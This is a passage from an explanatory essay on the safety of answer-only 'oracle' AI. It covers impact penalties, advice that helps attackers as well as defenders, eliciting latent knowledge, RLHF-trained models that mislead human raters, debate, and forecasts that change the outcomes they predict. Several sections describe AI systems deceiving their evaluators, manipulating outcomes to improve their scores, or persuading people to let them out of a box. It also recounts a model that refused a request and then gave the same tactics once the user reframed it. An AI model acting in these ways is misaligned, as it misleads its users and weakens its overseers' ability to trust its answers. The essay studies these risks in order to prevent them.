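Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random, so they contained no information about crates or vases. Surprisingly, five random goals were still enough to produce careful behaviour in a grid world where the robot could irreversibly push a crate into a corner. Goals that seem unrelated often depend on the same things, so protecting a few tends to protect the rest.

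The simplest version of the method still failed a test in which the robot could disable its own off-switch. The method looked only one step ahead, when shutdown had not yet happened, so it measured almost no difference between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. With the usual settings, the penalty was 1 when it should have been about 250. A proposed fix is to simulate several further steps of doing nothing, which should expose the difference.

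### Why a cure counts as a large impact

These penalties were invented for machines that act, but Karnofsky's program could use one too. Before ranking treatments, it would subtract a penalty from each one's score for how far the predicted world differs from the one in which the program gave no answer. This could help with harm from acting on an answer. If a cheap remedy damages the liver, the patient loses the ability to do many things, so the penalty could lower the remedy's score even if nobody had specified liver damage as a harm.

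Harm from reading an answer is more awkward to penalise, because the program has to predict what each possible answer will do to its readers. Karnofsky's fixed printing rule was supposed to keep such predictions out of the ranking.

The larger difficulty is that people ask for help because they want something to change, and these measures count that change too. Suppose the only variable in Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is whether a certain disease will kill more than a thousand people next year. The probability is 99% without the AI and 10% if the AI publishes a cure. R is then 0.89 out of a possible 1, although the only change is the one the users asked for. Attainable utility preservation would also count the change, because people who recover can do things they otherwise couldn't. Relative reachability penalizes less, since it doesn't count new possibilities. But if the cure wiped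 out the disease, the measure would still count every state in which the disease exists as a loss.

Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, and that would run into the same problem as in the vase example. With an inaction baseline, each patient who survives counts as a difference from the world without the AI, so the AI would score better if it cured the patients and then cancelled the consequences.

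The stepwise baseline removes the incentive because the AI is penalized only once for each change. But it also removes the incentive to undo changes that should be undone. An AI that opens the front door to go to the shops should close it again, but it gets no credit for doing so under this baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests returning to the earlier baseline and specifying in the task reward which effects belong to the task. Designers can't list everything the AI shouldn't do, but they might be able to specify that a saved vase should stay whole.

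This is reasonable for vases but less convincing for cured patients, who will go on to work, vote and have children. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that designers can't assign a reward to every consequence of a complicated task, and that a reward large enough to stop the AI from undoing its work might also make it ignore new side effects. It concludes that the problem was still unsolved.

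In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Victoria Krakovna whether a measure of side effects could be independent of what people want. She thought such a measure probably couldn't also be useful. But the penalty for side effects was supposed to save designers from having to describe human values. They may need to describe much less than a full set of values, but they still have to say which big changes are welcome.

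Designers could also lower μ until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then something dangerous at the next. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) automates the adjustment for agents by tightening the penalty after each observed failure and relaxing it otherwise. This method can keep the long-run failure rate below a chosen limit, provided somebody can recognise a failure when it happens.

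### Exempting the answer

Another problem for an oracle is that merely answering may count as a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report an AI's answer, argue about it, and change economic policy or AI research as a result. There may be no value of μ at which the AI says anything and still has a low impact.

Their simplest way round this is to exempt the message from the penalty. They imagine a second system that sends random messages when the AI is off. The penalty then compares a world in which the AI sent a particular message with one in which the same message was sent by chance. The effects of the words themselves are the same in both worlds, so the AI isn't penalised for them. The penalty still discourages the AI from influencing the world in any other way, but Armstrong and Levinstein say that it doesn't make the message safe. An answer-only design is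 already supposed to block those other routes, so this version of the penalty does little about the two harms that remain.

They also have a cleverer suggestion. Suppose an AI has to recommend one of a thousand stocks, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. If the AI is off, a stock chosen at random has a one in a thousand chance of being announced as the best. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI's advice succeeded with the world in which the random choice succeeded. Because both worlds include the success, the AI is penalized only for other differences between them.

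This handles the content of advice much better than a complete exemption, because a tip that made the owners rich by crashing the economy would not resemble a lucky guess. But it depends on a lucky guess being realistic. A protein made of 100 amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences. A sequence chosen at random would almost never cure anything, so we can't compare the outcome with an ordinary world in which someone guessed the cure.

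Another of their designs splits the answer between two AIs. Suppose people need two coordinates to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI gives one coordinate, and its goal counts only what happens in worlds where the other AI is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so each AI can give the right coordinate and still expect to change very little. The design requires a task that divides cleanly in two, and it fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

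### Advice that an attacker can read too

The harm an answer does can depend on who receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) begins with an example. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to suspect that a coworker was planning to do this to them and asked what to look out for, the model listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

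They ask whether a sufficiently capable oracle could find advice that helps only the right person. In their model, a defender and an attacker play a zero-sum game, in which anything one gains is lost by the other. Both know the payoffs, but they may not have enough computing power to work out their best strategies. The oracle has no such limit. Mattsson and colleagues prove that these three conditions can't all hold:

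- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, the advice does not let the attacker work out his.
- The oracle gives the same advice to everyone, along with everything needed to interpret it.

The reason is that knowing one player's best strategy makes the other's much easier to calculate. Suppose a guard can watch one of two vaults, which hold 3 million and 1 million, and a thief can rob one of them. The guard does best by choosing at random, watching the larger vault three-quarters of the time, so that the expected loss is 750,000 whichever vault the thief tries. A thief who learns this can solve one equation to find his own best strategy, which is to try the larger vault a quarter of the time. In a game with thousands of options, both players might be unable to find their best strategies unaided. But an attacker who has the defender's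 strategy can find his own by solving a set of linear equations.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve linear equations. It covers games without certain exact ties, which is nearly all games. It shows a real trade-off only if finding a best strategy from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists generally believe but have not proved.

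The theorem uses "harm" in a narrow sense, to mean what the attacker becomes able to calculate. In this case, a guard who follows the advice loses at most 750,000 on average, even if the thief has read it too, so the thief's knowledge would hurt only guards who ignore the advice. The theorem suggests that a complete list of harms wouldn't be enough for an oracle that can't tell its readers apart, since the same words may be useful to both sides. It doesn't prove that every objective leaves something out.

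Each condition suggests a possible safeguard. A company can vet its users, or the oracle can ask follow-up questions that a real victim could easily answer, although a determined attacker may learn to imitate a victim. The oracle can also give less precise advice, but this makes it somewhat less useful to honest users.

Mattsson and colleagues also look at cases where the players lack information instead of computing power. An oracle can sometimes help the defender by revealing some facts and withholding others, but the attacker can also learn from its silence. In one of their examples, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who doesn't know which makes a minor attack, leaving the defender with a score of 2. An oracle that tries to help by announcing when the defender is strong deters any attack in that case and raises the score to 3. But when the oracle stays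 silent, the attacker concludes that the defender is weak and makes a major attack, and the score falls to −10. The oracle therefore lowers the defender's average score from 2 to −3.5. Designers who plan to prevent harm by withholding answers have to consider what people will infer from a refusal.

### The question nobody asked

If designers can't put every side effect into the objective, users might still catch the rest by reading a plan before they act on it. This was the main safeguard in Karnofsky's proposal. John Wentworth's post *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes a case where this safeguard fails even though the AI answers correctly and isn't trying to deceive anyone.

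A user asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online. He never thought to ask whether somebody could easily turn the design into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but his request didn't call for that information. Before long, anyone can use the plans to build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

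Wentworth points out that the user in the story has no chance to learn from the mistake, because nobody can take information back once it has spread. He also points out that people want a powerful AI for problems they can't fully understand, which are the problems where they are least likely to know what to ask. He compares tool AI to a table saw, whose danger is obvious to an adult, unlike the danger of an unfamiliar reactor.

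He prefers safety features that designers build in once to precautions that every user has to remember. If each use carries a 1% chance that the user misses a serious danger, the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent uses is about 63%. A commenter replied that people learn, and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries. If the chance of a miss starts at 1% and halves with every use, the total chance never exceeds 2%. This reply works well for ordinary accidents but less well for garage bombs, because the first few might do too much harm before people learn from them.

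The same commenter objected that supporters of tool AI had never claimed it couldn't cause harm, only that it wouldn't work against its users. Wentworth's story doesn't refute that narrower claim. Another commenter thought the story was really about dangerous technology reaching everyone, which seems partly right. But the story does undermine the hope that a well-meaning user who can inspect the answer is enough to prevent harm.

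Another comment suggests how a system that imitates human writing might come to omit side effects. Suppose 99% of the people who invent a garage reactor notice the danger and keep quiet, while 1% don't notice and publish. A model trained to predict published articles will write the kind of article the 1% would write. The warning is missing because the inventors who noticed the danger didn't publish, not because anyone chose to leave it out.

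An AI told to mention any relevant side effects would need some idea of which effects the user cares about, as with the music collection in Yudkowsky's burning house. If it instead mentioned whichever effects change the world most, it would run into the same problems with distance measures.

One participant in the discussion proposed "consent-based helpfulness", in which the AI helps only once it believes the user understands the implications. In the reactor example, the AI would keep talking with the user until they understood and approved of the consequences for society. This makes the AI responsible for the user's understanding, which is probably right. But the AI still has to decide which implications matter and how to judge whether the user understands them.

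A warning can also do harm when people read it. If the plans include a warning that the reactor makes a good bomb, everyone who downloads them learns this. Telling the inventor privately would be much safer, and is one way to drop Mattsson and colleagues' third condition.

### Rewarding what the system knows

Users can't always find the dangers by reading more carefully, as Yudkowsky's examples of a protein and a chess program show. A reader who spent one second on each position in a billion-position search would need about 32 years. Since he wrote, programs such as AlphaFold have made the shapes of many proteins much easier to predict, but a protein's shape alone doesn't reveal all its effects on the body.

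The system may have worked out some of these effects itself, so its designers would like to train it to report them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu explain why this is difficult in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose predicted image looks good. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have represented the theft internally to predict the image, but the people see a diamond.

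The designers therefore train a second part of the system, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it when its answer matches the one human checkers believe is correct. A reporter can do well by translating what the system has worked out about the diamond, but it can also do well by predicting what a person would conclude from the camera and giving that answer.

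Suppose the designers have 1,000 training questions. If the checkers are right about all of them, both reporters score 1,000, and the training gives no reason to prefer the honest one. If the checkers are fooled in 20 cases, the honest reporter scores 980 and the imitator still scores 1,000. More questions of the same kind would only widen the gap.

The 2021 report looks for a training method that would favour the honest reporter even in the worst case. It goes through a series of proposals, such as making the imitator harder to learn than the translator, and describes a way each might fail. This shows that the ordinary reward doesn't guarantee honest reports, but not that real systems usually become imitators. That depends partly on which reporter is easier to learn.

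### What happens when people check

An early experiment suggests that the worry is realistic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They asked people to judge programs written to solve coding problems and answers to questions about long passages, usually allowing three to ten minutes for each, and compared these judgements with the known correct answers.

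After the training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and about 18 for the programs.

The models were small by present standards, and longer checks would probably have caught more mistakes. The result is still evidence against treating a reader's approval as proof of a good answer, especially if the system was trained on that approval. People who review many answers may have less than three minutes for each.

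Debate is meant to help the reader. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them, so a misleading argument faces criticism from an equally capable opponent. Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this on people in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges who talked to two AI advisers arguing opposite sides were more accurate than judges who talked to only one, by up to about 10 percentage points. People who had started out sceptical of mainstream views also improved.

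This is encouraging, but the task was easier for human judges than Wentworth's reactor would be. Experts had already settled the claims, and someone had chosen the question. A debate about whether the reactor will produce electricity could be honest and never mention bombs. An argument can also be too complicated for a judge to find the faulty step, and Overman and Bayati review research on these "obfuscated arguments". They note that most methods for supervising stronger systems have experimental support but no formal guarantee.

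### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The best argument for relying on checks is that many answers are hard to find but easy to verify. One of Mattsson and colleagues' games contains a good example, the puzzle of dividing a set of numbers into two groups with the same total. For 14, 11, 9, 8, 7 and 5, it takes some trial and error to find 14 + 8 + 5 and 11 + 9 + 7, but once you are shown the groups, you only have to add them up. No known method solves every large version of this puzzle quickly, but checking a solution stays easy.

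An oracle for problems whose answers are easy to check could be very useful without being trusted at all. It might use what it knows about you to choose among several correct answers, but it couldn't convince you that a wrong answer was correct. For example, anyone can check a twenty-move solution to a Rubik's Cube by carrying out the moves and looking at the cube.

How easily a user can check an answer depends on what it claims. You can confirm that a route takes 30 minutes by driving it. To confirm that it is the quickest route, you would have to compare it with all the others, and to confirm that it has no bad effects, you would have to know which effects would be bad. Similarly, a laboratory can test whether a protein kills cancer cells in a dish, but finding out whether it harms the liver ten years later takes much longer.

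Mathematics allows stronger checks, because a computer can do them. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) compare two kinds of mathematical software. Computer algebra systems calculate answers, such as the solution to an equation. Interactive theorem provers check proofs, and accept a step only if it follows from a fixed set of axioms. Sarma and Hay argue for combining the two, so that calculated answers can be checked as rigorously as proofs.

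This is a large advantage for an oracle. Nobody has to read the proof, which can be far too long for that, or find it convincing, because the checker applies fixed rules and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. The designers have to trust the checker and the axioms, but not the system that produced the proof.

The drawback is that somebody has to state the problem in formal terms. Sarma and Hay explain that writing a proof for a theorem prover is often harder than the most rigorous ordinary mathematics, and that engineers mainly use these systems where mistakes are very expensive, as in computer chips and critical software. They also warn that a larger AI could exploit flaws in a mathematical oracle to give answers that are hard to verify.

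Formal checking is therefore most useful where people can say exactly what they want. Wentworth's user could ask for a proof that the reactor's casing will withstand a certain pressure, and a computer could verify it. But to get a proof that nobody can turn the reactor into a bomb, he would have to think of that danger himself and formally describe everything a person in a garage might do with the parts.

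## What happens when an answer changes the thing it predicts?

A forecast seems much easier to check than the plans for a reactor. If an oracle predicts a 30% chance that a bank will fail this month, its designers can wait to see whether the bank fails and reward the oracle accordingly. They don't have to understand how it reached the number or describe any human values. This makes accuracy an attractive objective for a system that only gives answers.

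A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 30% forecast was good, so the reward has to work on average. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true estimate. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, traces such rules to Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. Brier's rule counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better, and a 30% forecast of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

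If the true chance is q and the forecaster announces p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), is the uncertainty of the event. For rain with a true chance of 30%, it is 0.21 whatever the forecaster announces. The other term is the squared gap between the announcement and the true chance, q. The forecaster can change only the gap, so the best announcement is q.

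Another proper rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers train large language models on the negative of this score.

The derivation treats q as a fixed number. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper that explicitly assumes the forecaster cannot influence the event. That assumption is safe for forecasts of rain but not for forecasts of bank failures, because predicting that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure.

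### A forecast that can start a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's forecast of the chance of a run on a bank. Some readers withdraw their money in response, so if the published chance is p, the true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8p.

An honest forecast has to be true after people have read it, so p must equal 0.1 + 0.8p. The only solution is 50%. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because announcing it leads to the same number. Putting 0.1 + 0.8p in place of q gives the expected squared error of any announcement:

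(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Squared gap | Uncertainty of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. An oracle that announces 0% or 100% adds 0.01 to its error by misstating the chance, but removes 0.16 by making the event easier to predict.

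The two extremes score the same, although one leaves a 10% chance of a run and the other a 90% chance. The savers care about that difference, but squared error doesn't measure it. Armstrong hoped that people with opposing values could all agree on an oracle that answers accurately. They could agree on this scoring rule, but whatever breaks the tie would still determine whether a run is likely.

The honest forecast wouldn't protect the savers either. It leads to a run half the time, while a false forecast of 0% leads to one only a tenth of the time. Boeken and colleagues note that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome. In this case, an editor who knew how readers would react might reasonably decide to publish nothing.

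The example depends on readers reacting strongly to the forecast. If the true chance were 0.3 + 0.4p, the honest forecast would still be 50%, but it would now have the best expected score, 0.25, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. In this symmetrical case, the extreme forecasts score better only if each percentage point added to the announced forecast raises the true chance by more than half a point.

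When the honest forecast isn't 50%, weaker influence is enough to distort it. Suppose another bank's true chance of a run is 0.24 + 0.2p when the announced forecast is p, so that the honest forecast is 30%. The announcement with the best expected score is about 23%, which makes the true chance about 29%. Lowering the forecast makes a run slightly less likely and therefore easier to predict, which improves the expected score by more than the gap between the forecast and the true chance reduces it.

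In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) show the general structure in a diagram whose arrows represent causes. One arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, and another runs from there to the reward. They prove that such a path can give the system an incentive to control the world, though how much it would gain depends on the numbers assigned to the diagram. In their example, a respected question-answering system forecasts a company's bankruptcy, and the forecast comes true because investors lose confidence. Cutting the arrow to the reward removes the incentive. Cutting the arrow from the answer leaves the incentive but removes the system's power to act on it. A counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, always has one of the two arrows cut.

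Some forecasts make themselves wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government introduces social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% leads to few cases, and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no forecast can be right. This happens because the policy changes suddenly at 50%. If the true chance changes smoothly with the announced forecast, there is always at least one forecast that matches the chance it produces.

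The forecaster in this example can avoid the problem by making a conditional forecast that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision. A newspaper could similarly publish the chance that a bank fails if a tenth of its savers withdraw. But savers mostly want to know how many others will withdraw, which the conditional forecast doesn't predict.

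### How dishonest can the best-scoring forecast be?

Oesterheld and colleagues studied how much a forecaster can gain by misstating a chance if it knows how its announcements affect the outcome and picks the one with the best expected score. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one honest forecast where another announcement scores better. A rule is strictly proper if any misstatement lowers the expected score when the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. The problem can occur even when readers react weakly to the forecast.

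They also show that when the effect of announcing a forecast is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it gives some outcome a chance of 0. Under squared error, a small misstatement near the honest forecast barely worsens the score, because the square of a small gap is tiny. But the misstatement also changes the uncertainty of the event at a steady rate, so a small one that makes the event less uncertain nearly always improves the expected score.

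Large lies are harder to profit from. For a yes-or-no question scored by squared error, their bound can be written as

gap ≤ L × (distance of the announcement from 50%)

where L is the most that the true chance can move for each point of the announcement. At the second bank, L is 0.2 and the best announcement is about 27 points from 50%, so the gap can be at most 5.3 points. This is exactly the gap that the best-scoring forecast has.

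This bound limits how far a forecast can be from the truth, but not how much damage it can do. At the first bank, the best-scoring forecasts are only 10 percentage points from the truth, which many readers would consider quite accurate, but they move the chance of a run from 50% to either 10% or 90%. A forecaster can have a good record either because it describes the world well or because its forecasts have made events more predictable.

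For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on L can make the gap as small as they like through their choice of scoring rule. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that makes the gap very small must also make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

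They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 1,000 random relationships between the forecast and the true chances. In the 948 runs that finished within the time limit, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true chances was 0.10, which is about the same as moving seven points of probability from one outcome to another. Forecasts often have a lot of influence in this toy model, so we can't use it to estimate how large the errors would be for a real newspaper and a real bank.

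Boeken and colleagues suggest a more direct repair, scoring only the gap and leaving out the uncertainty of the event. At the first bank, the squared gap is (0.1 − 0.2p)², which is zero only at 50%, so the honest forecast gets the best score. Nobody can observe the gap in a single case, because the bank either has a run or doesn't. But if the paper publishes the same forecast for many similar banks, it can compare the forecast with the share that have runs and correct for chance. This is an improvement where there are enough similar cases, but it would do little for a forecast about a unique event, such as a war.

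An honest forecaster may have more than one honest forecast to choose from. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest forecasts, because announcing any of them makes it the true chance of a run. Under squared error, 10% and 90% have equally good expected scores, and both beat 60%. If the forecaster can also misstate the chance, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance about 95%. Scoring only the gap between the announced chance and the true chance removes the reward for this lie, but the honest 10% and 90% forecasts still score equally well.

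### An adviser whose best score comes from bad advice

The same problem can make people choose a worse option. Suppose a clinic's program rates two treatments, and the patient always takes the one with the higher rating. Treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 10%. The clinic scores the program by squared error on the treatment the patient takes, since it can't observe what the other would have done.

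If the program reports its actual estimates, the patient takes A, and the expected error is 0.25. If it rates A at 5% and B at 10%, the patient takes B, and the expected error is 0.09. The false rating reduces the expected error by almost two-thirds, but it also reduces the patient's chance of recovery by four-fifths.

The clinic's records would make the program look accurate, because it rated B at 10% and B worked for 10% of the patients who took it. Its false prediction was about A, which nobody took. Boeken and colleagues present a similar example, adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010), and distinguish accuracy about the options people take, which is all the data can show, from accuracy about the options they don't take.

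*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives methods for finding predictors that shape outcomes, yet whose predictions no test with limited computing power can tell apart from what happens. A good track record is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is useful if its predictions helped create that record.

Othman and Sandholm proved that the clinic can't solve its problem by finding a better formula of the same kind. If people always take the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all options alike can require accuracy about the chosen option and also remove every gain from lying about the others. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), which presents ways to score written advice, explains that the advice in such cases determines which outcome anyone observes. The ordinary argument for proper scoring rules assumes that advice has no such effect.

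One solution is for the user to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. Chen and colleagues showed that honest reporting can then be the best policy. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that the scorer also has to divide each score by the chance that the user would pick that option.

Suppose patients take the higher-rated treatment 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Without the division, the false ratings still have the lower expected error, about 0.13 compared with 0.23 for the honest ones. With the division, an error on a treatment that patients take a tenth of the time counts ten times as much. This cancels the effect of how often patients take each treatment, so the expected total is just the error on A plus the error on B. The honest ratings now have the lower total, 0.34 compared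 with 0.54 for the false ones.

Assigning treatments at random lowers the patients' overall chance of recovery from 50% to 46%, because some of them have to take B. The clinic could reduce B's share to 1%, but each error on B would then count a hundred times as much, which would make individual scores very erratic. Some options are also too dangerous to try at random, such as a government plan that might start a war.

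The clinic could instead score the program by how well the patient does. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the general method for forecasts that don't influence events, which is to assume that someone acts on the forecast in the best way and to score the forecaster by the result. Boeken and colleagues report that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showed this also works for an adviser. If the program scores 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, honest ratings average 0.5 and the false ratings average 0.1.

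This gives the program a reason to recommend the better treatment, but not to rate it accurately. The program could rate A at 99% and still earn 0.5, because patients would still take A. Boeken and colleagues add a reward for accuracy that is too small to outweigh the difference between two options. In the clinic, the treatments differ by 0.4, so with an accuracy reward of at most 0.3, the program earns the most by recommending A and rating it at exactly 50%. To set that limit, the clinic has to know roughly how far apart the treatments are before it gets the advice.

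The larger problem is that the program's objective is now an outcome in the world, so someone has to decide which outcomes count. Scoring forecasts by accuracy was supposed to avoid that decision. If the clinic counts recoveries but not liver damage, the program will select advice that increases recoveries, without regard to liver damage.

The guarantee also depends on the program affecting patients only through their choice of treatment. In the earlier disease example, the false claim about the cheap remedy worked by making patients take every dose, so scoring by recovery would still reward it. This method is therefore much better suited to choices where the wording has no further effect, such as which part to fit in an engine, than to choices where the patient's confidence matters.

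Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) takes another approach, competition between two or more forecasters, each of which can gain only what the others lose. Making the outcome easier to predict gives a forecaster no advantage, because it helps its rivals just as much. Suppose both of the clinic's programs rate A at only 5%, so patients take B. If patients go by the most optimistic rating for each treatment, either program can win by raising its rating of A to an honest 50%. Patients then take A, and the honest program has the smaller error. The proof shows that the forecasters end up leading the user to the best option, but it assumes they know the true chances.

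These methods all require some knowledge of how forecasts lead to choices, or else more forecasters or data. Boeken and colleagues prove that some requirement like this is unavoidable. If the scorer knows only that the forecast affects the outcome by influencing the choice, no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts, even about the options people take.

### Does ordinary training find these forecasts?

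Everything so far concerns which forecast gets the best score, but a real system might never find that forecast. In the 2012 discussion of Karnofsky's tool, one participant claimed that somebody would have to program this kind of manipulation on purpose, and another thought it could emerge by itself. In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a company's machine learns to predict almost anything. Its only objective is accuracy, and the characters also disagree about whether that could lead it to manipulate the world.

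*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it describes. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A predictor is *performatively optimal* if no other predictor would have a lower error when each is measured on the outcomes it causes. It is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the resulting data would give the same predictor. An optimal predictor's influence on outcomes helps lower its error, while a stable one has only reached a point where its predictions and the outcomes agree.

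A version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, shows the difference. A lender divides borrowers into a risky group and a safe group, which would default 70% and 30% of the time if the lender treated them the same. For every 10 points that a prediction lies above or below 50%, the group's actual default rate moves another 2 points in the same direction. The stable predictions are 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates that result. The optimal predictions are about 83% and 17%, but the actual rates that result are about 77% and 23%. The optimal predictions exaggerate the difference between the groups because this pushes the actual rates further apart, which makes each borrower easier to predict.

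Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable predictor if the measure of error is suitably curved and small changes to the predictor have small enough effects on people. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. They also give conditions under which the stable predictor is close to the optimal one, so the difference between them doesn't always matter.

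At the first bank it matters a lot. Suppose the paper starts by announcing a 20% chance of a run. Runs then happen 26% of the time, so the designers retrain the oracle to announce 26%. That raises the true chance to about 31%, and further retraining moves the forecast towards 50%. This is the honest forecast, but it also has the worst expected score.

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that common training methods differ in the same way. Suppose the oracle currently announces a 30% chance of a run, and this announcement makes the true chance 34%.

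One method compares each forecast with what happened and moves the next forecast slightly towards the outcome, so it goes up after a run and down after a quiet month. Because runs happen a little more often than the oracle announces, the forecast rises on average until it reaches 50%. The update doesn't account for the forecast's own effect on the outcome.

The other method tries different announcements and keeps those that score best. Announcing 20% gives an expected error of about 0.20, compared with 0.23 for 30% and 0.24 for 40%, so the forecast falls until it reaches 0%. If it had started above 50%, it would have risen to 100%. The program can do this without a theory of bank runs or newspaper readers.

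Both systems have the same objective and start from the same forecast about the same bank, but they move in opposite directions. Whether training for accuracy rewards manipulation therefore depends on the training method, and people who disagree about it can both be right if they have different methods in mind. Training on a fixed collection of old text can't directly reward influence, because the text already exists. Reinforcement learning on live reactions works more like trial and error. Wen's misleading models came from reinforcement learning that rewarded people's approval.

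Settling on an honest forecast is safer than searching for the best-scoring one, but it can still do harm. In the bank with three honest forecasts, retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above. The oracle's starting point, which is an accident, therefore determines whether the bank will probably collapse, even though nothing in the process aims at a collapse.

A system may also make self-fulfilling predictions without a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a blog post on Demski's machine, considers a predictor that has only a rough outside view of itself and believes that extremely accurate predictors exist. For instance, it might learn from old newspapers that a run usually follows when a respected forecaster predicts one. If it counts itself among the respected forecasters, its own tentative forecast of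 a run becomes evidence that a run will happen. The mechanism is plausible but has not been demonstrated. It suggests that keeping a system ignorant of its own workings would not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling predictions.

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the safer training method may fail to converge, and that the trained system may pursue a different objective when given new questions. Designers can also accidentally bring back the reward for influence if they try many versions of a training method and keep the one whose forecasts score best over a long period. This is a search for good scores by trial and error, even if every update treats the outcomes as fixed.

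The same selection can happen after training. Suppose a newspaper tries three oracles for a few years, in towns that all have banks like the first one. One oracle always announces 0%, one 50% and one 100%. The newspaper keeps the one with the lowest squared error, so it will probably drop the 50% oracle, which is the only honest one, even though nobody trained any of them to influence savers.

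## Can the system be left with nothing to gain from influencing its reader?

The newspaper that dropped its only honest oracle scored forecasts after savers had read them, so an oracle could improve its score by changing what the savers did. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs that try to remove this reward. In the first, the oracle earns a score only for forecasts that nobody reads. In the second, people read every answer, but the oracle has to choose each one from a short list of answers that its designers believe are harmless.

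They assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and always picks the answer that earns the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to let it out of its box, which would earn it the highest reward. If people ask this oracle a question and read the reply, it will give an answer that gets it out. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe with a weaker system.

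### Scoring only what nobody reads

The designers could switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone looks, and give it no reward. It would then gain nothing from manipulating its readers, but it would gain nothing from answering well either. The first design, the counterfactual oracle, gets round this with an occasional random event called an erasure. The oracle first commits to an answer, and then one of two things happens:

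- Usually there is no erasure. The oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and then people read the answer.
- Occasionally there is an erasure. Nobody ever reads the answer, but an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores it.

Let F be the number that people want to know, o the oracle's answer and S a proper scoring rule. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

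R = I_E · S(F, o)

If erasures have probability e, the expected reward is e times the expected score in the cases where an erasure happens. The factor e is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected score in those cases is
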